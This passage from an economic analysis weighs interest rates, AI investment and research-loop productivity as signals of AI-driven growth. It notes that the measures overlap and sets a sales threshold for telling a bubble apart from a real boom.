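Interest rates could move first because a change in expectations is enough to move them. They are also the easiest to misread, since many other forces affect them and theory doesn't firmly establish which way AI would push them. Investment is harder to misread. It has risen roughly fivefold in three years, and companies would hardly spend this much if they expected AI to have almost no effect. But it reflects what companies believe and is weak evidence of whether they are right. The research loop is the only one of the three that measures what the technology does, and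 it would matter most for explosive growth, but its key number is a rough estimate from a survey.

The measures also overlap. Borrowing to build data centres can raise interest rates, and the same investment pays for the computing power that AI researchers use. If interest rates, investment and research output all rose together, that would be weaker evidence than three independent signals.

The combination of high investment and fairly low interest rates seen in 2026 is consistent with a bubble as well as with Wachter and Wachter's model. Sales should distinguish between the two before GDP does. In the moderate scenario, the AI sector's annual output has to rise from about $720 billion to about $2 trillion. If it stays well below that after the data centres are running, the companies have overbuilt. If it reaches that level, the next step is to check whether the customers' own output has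 risen too.
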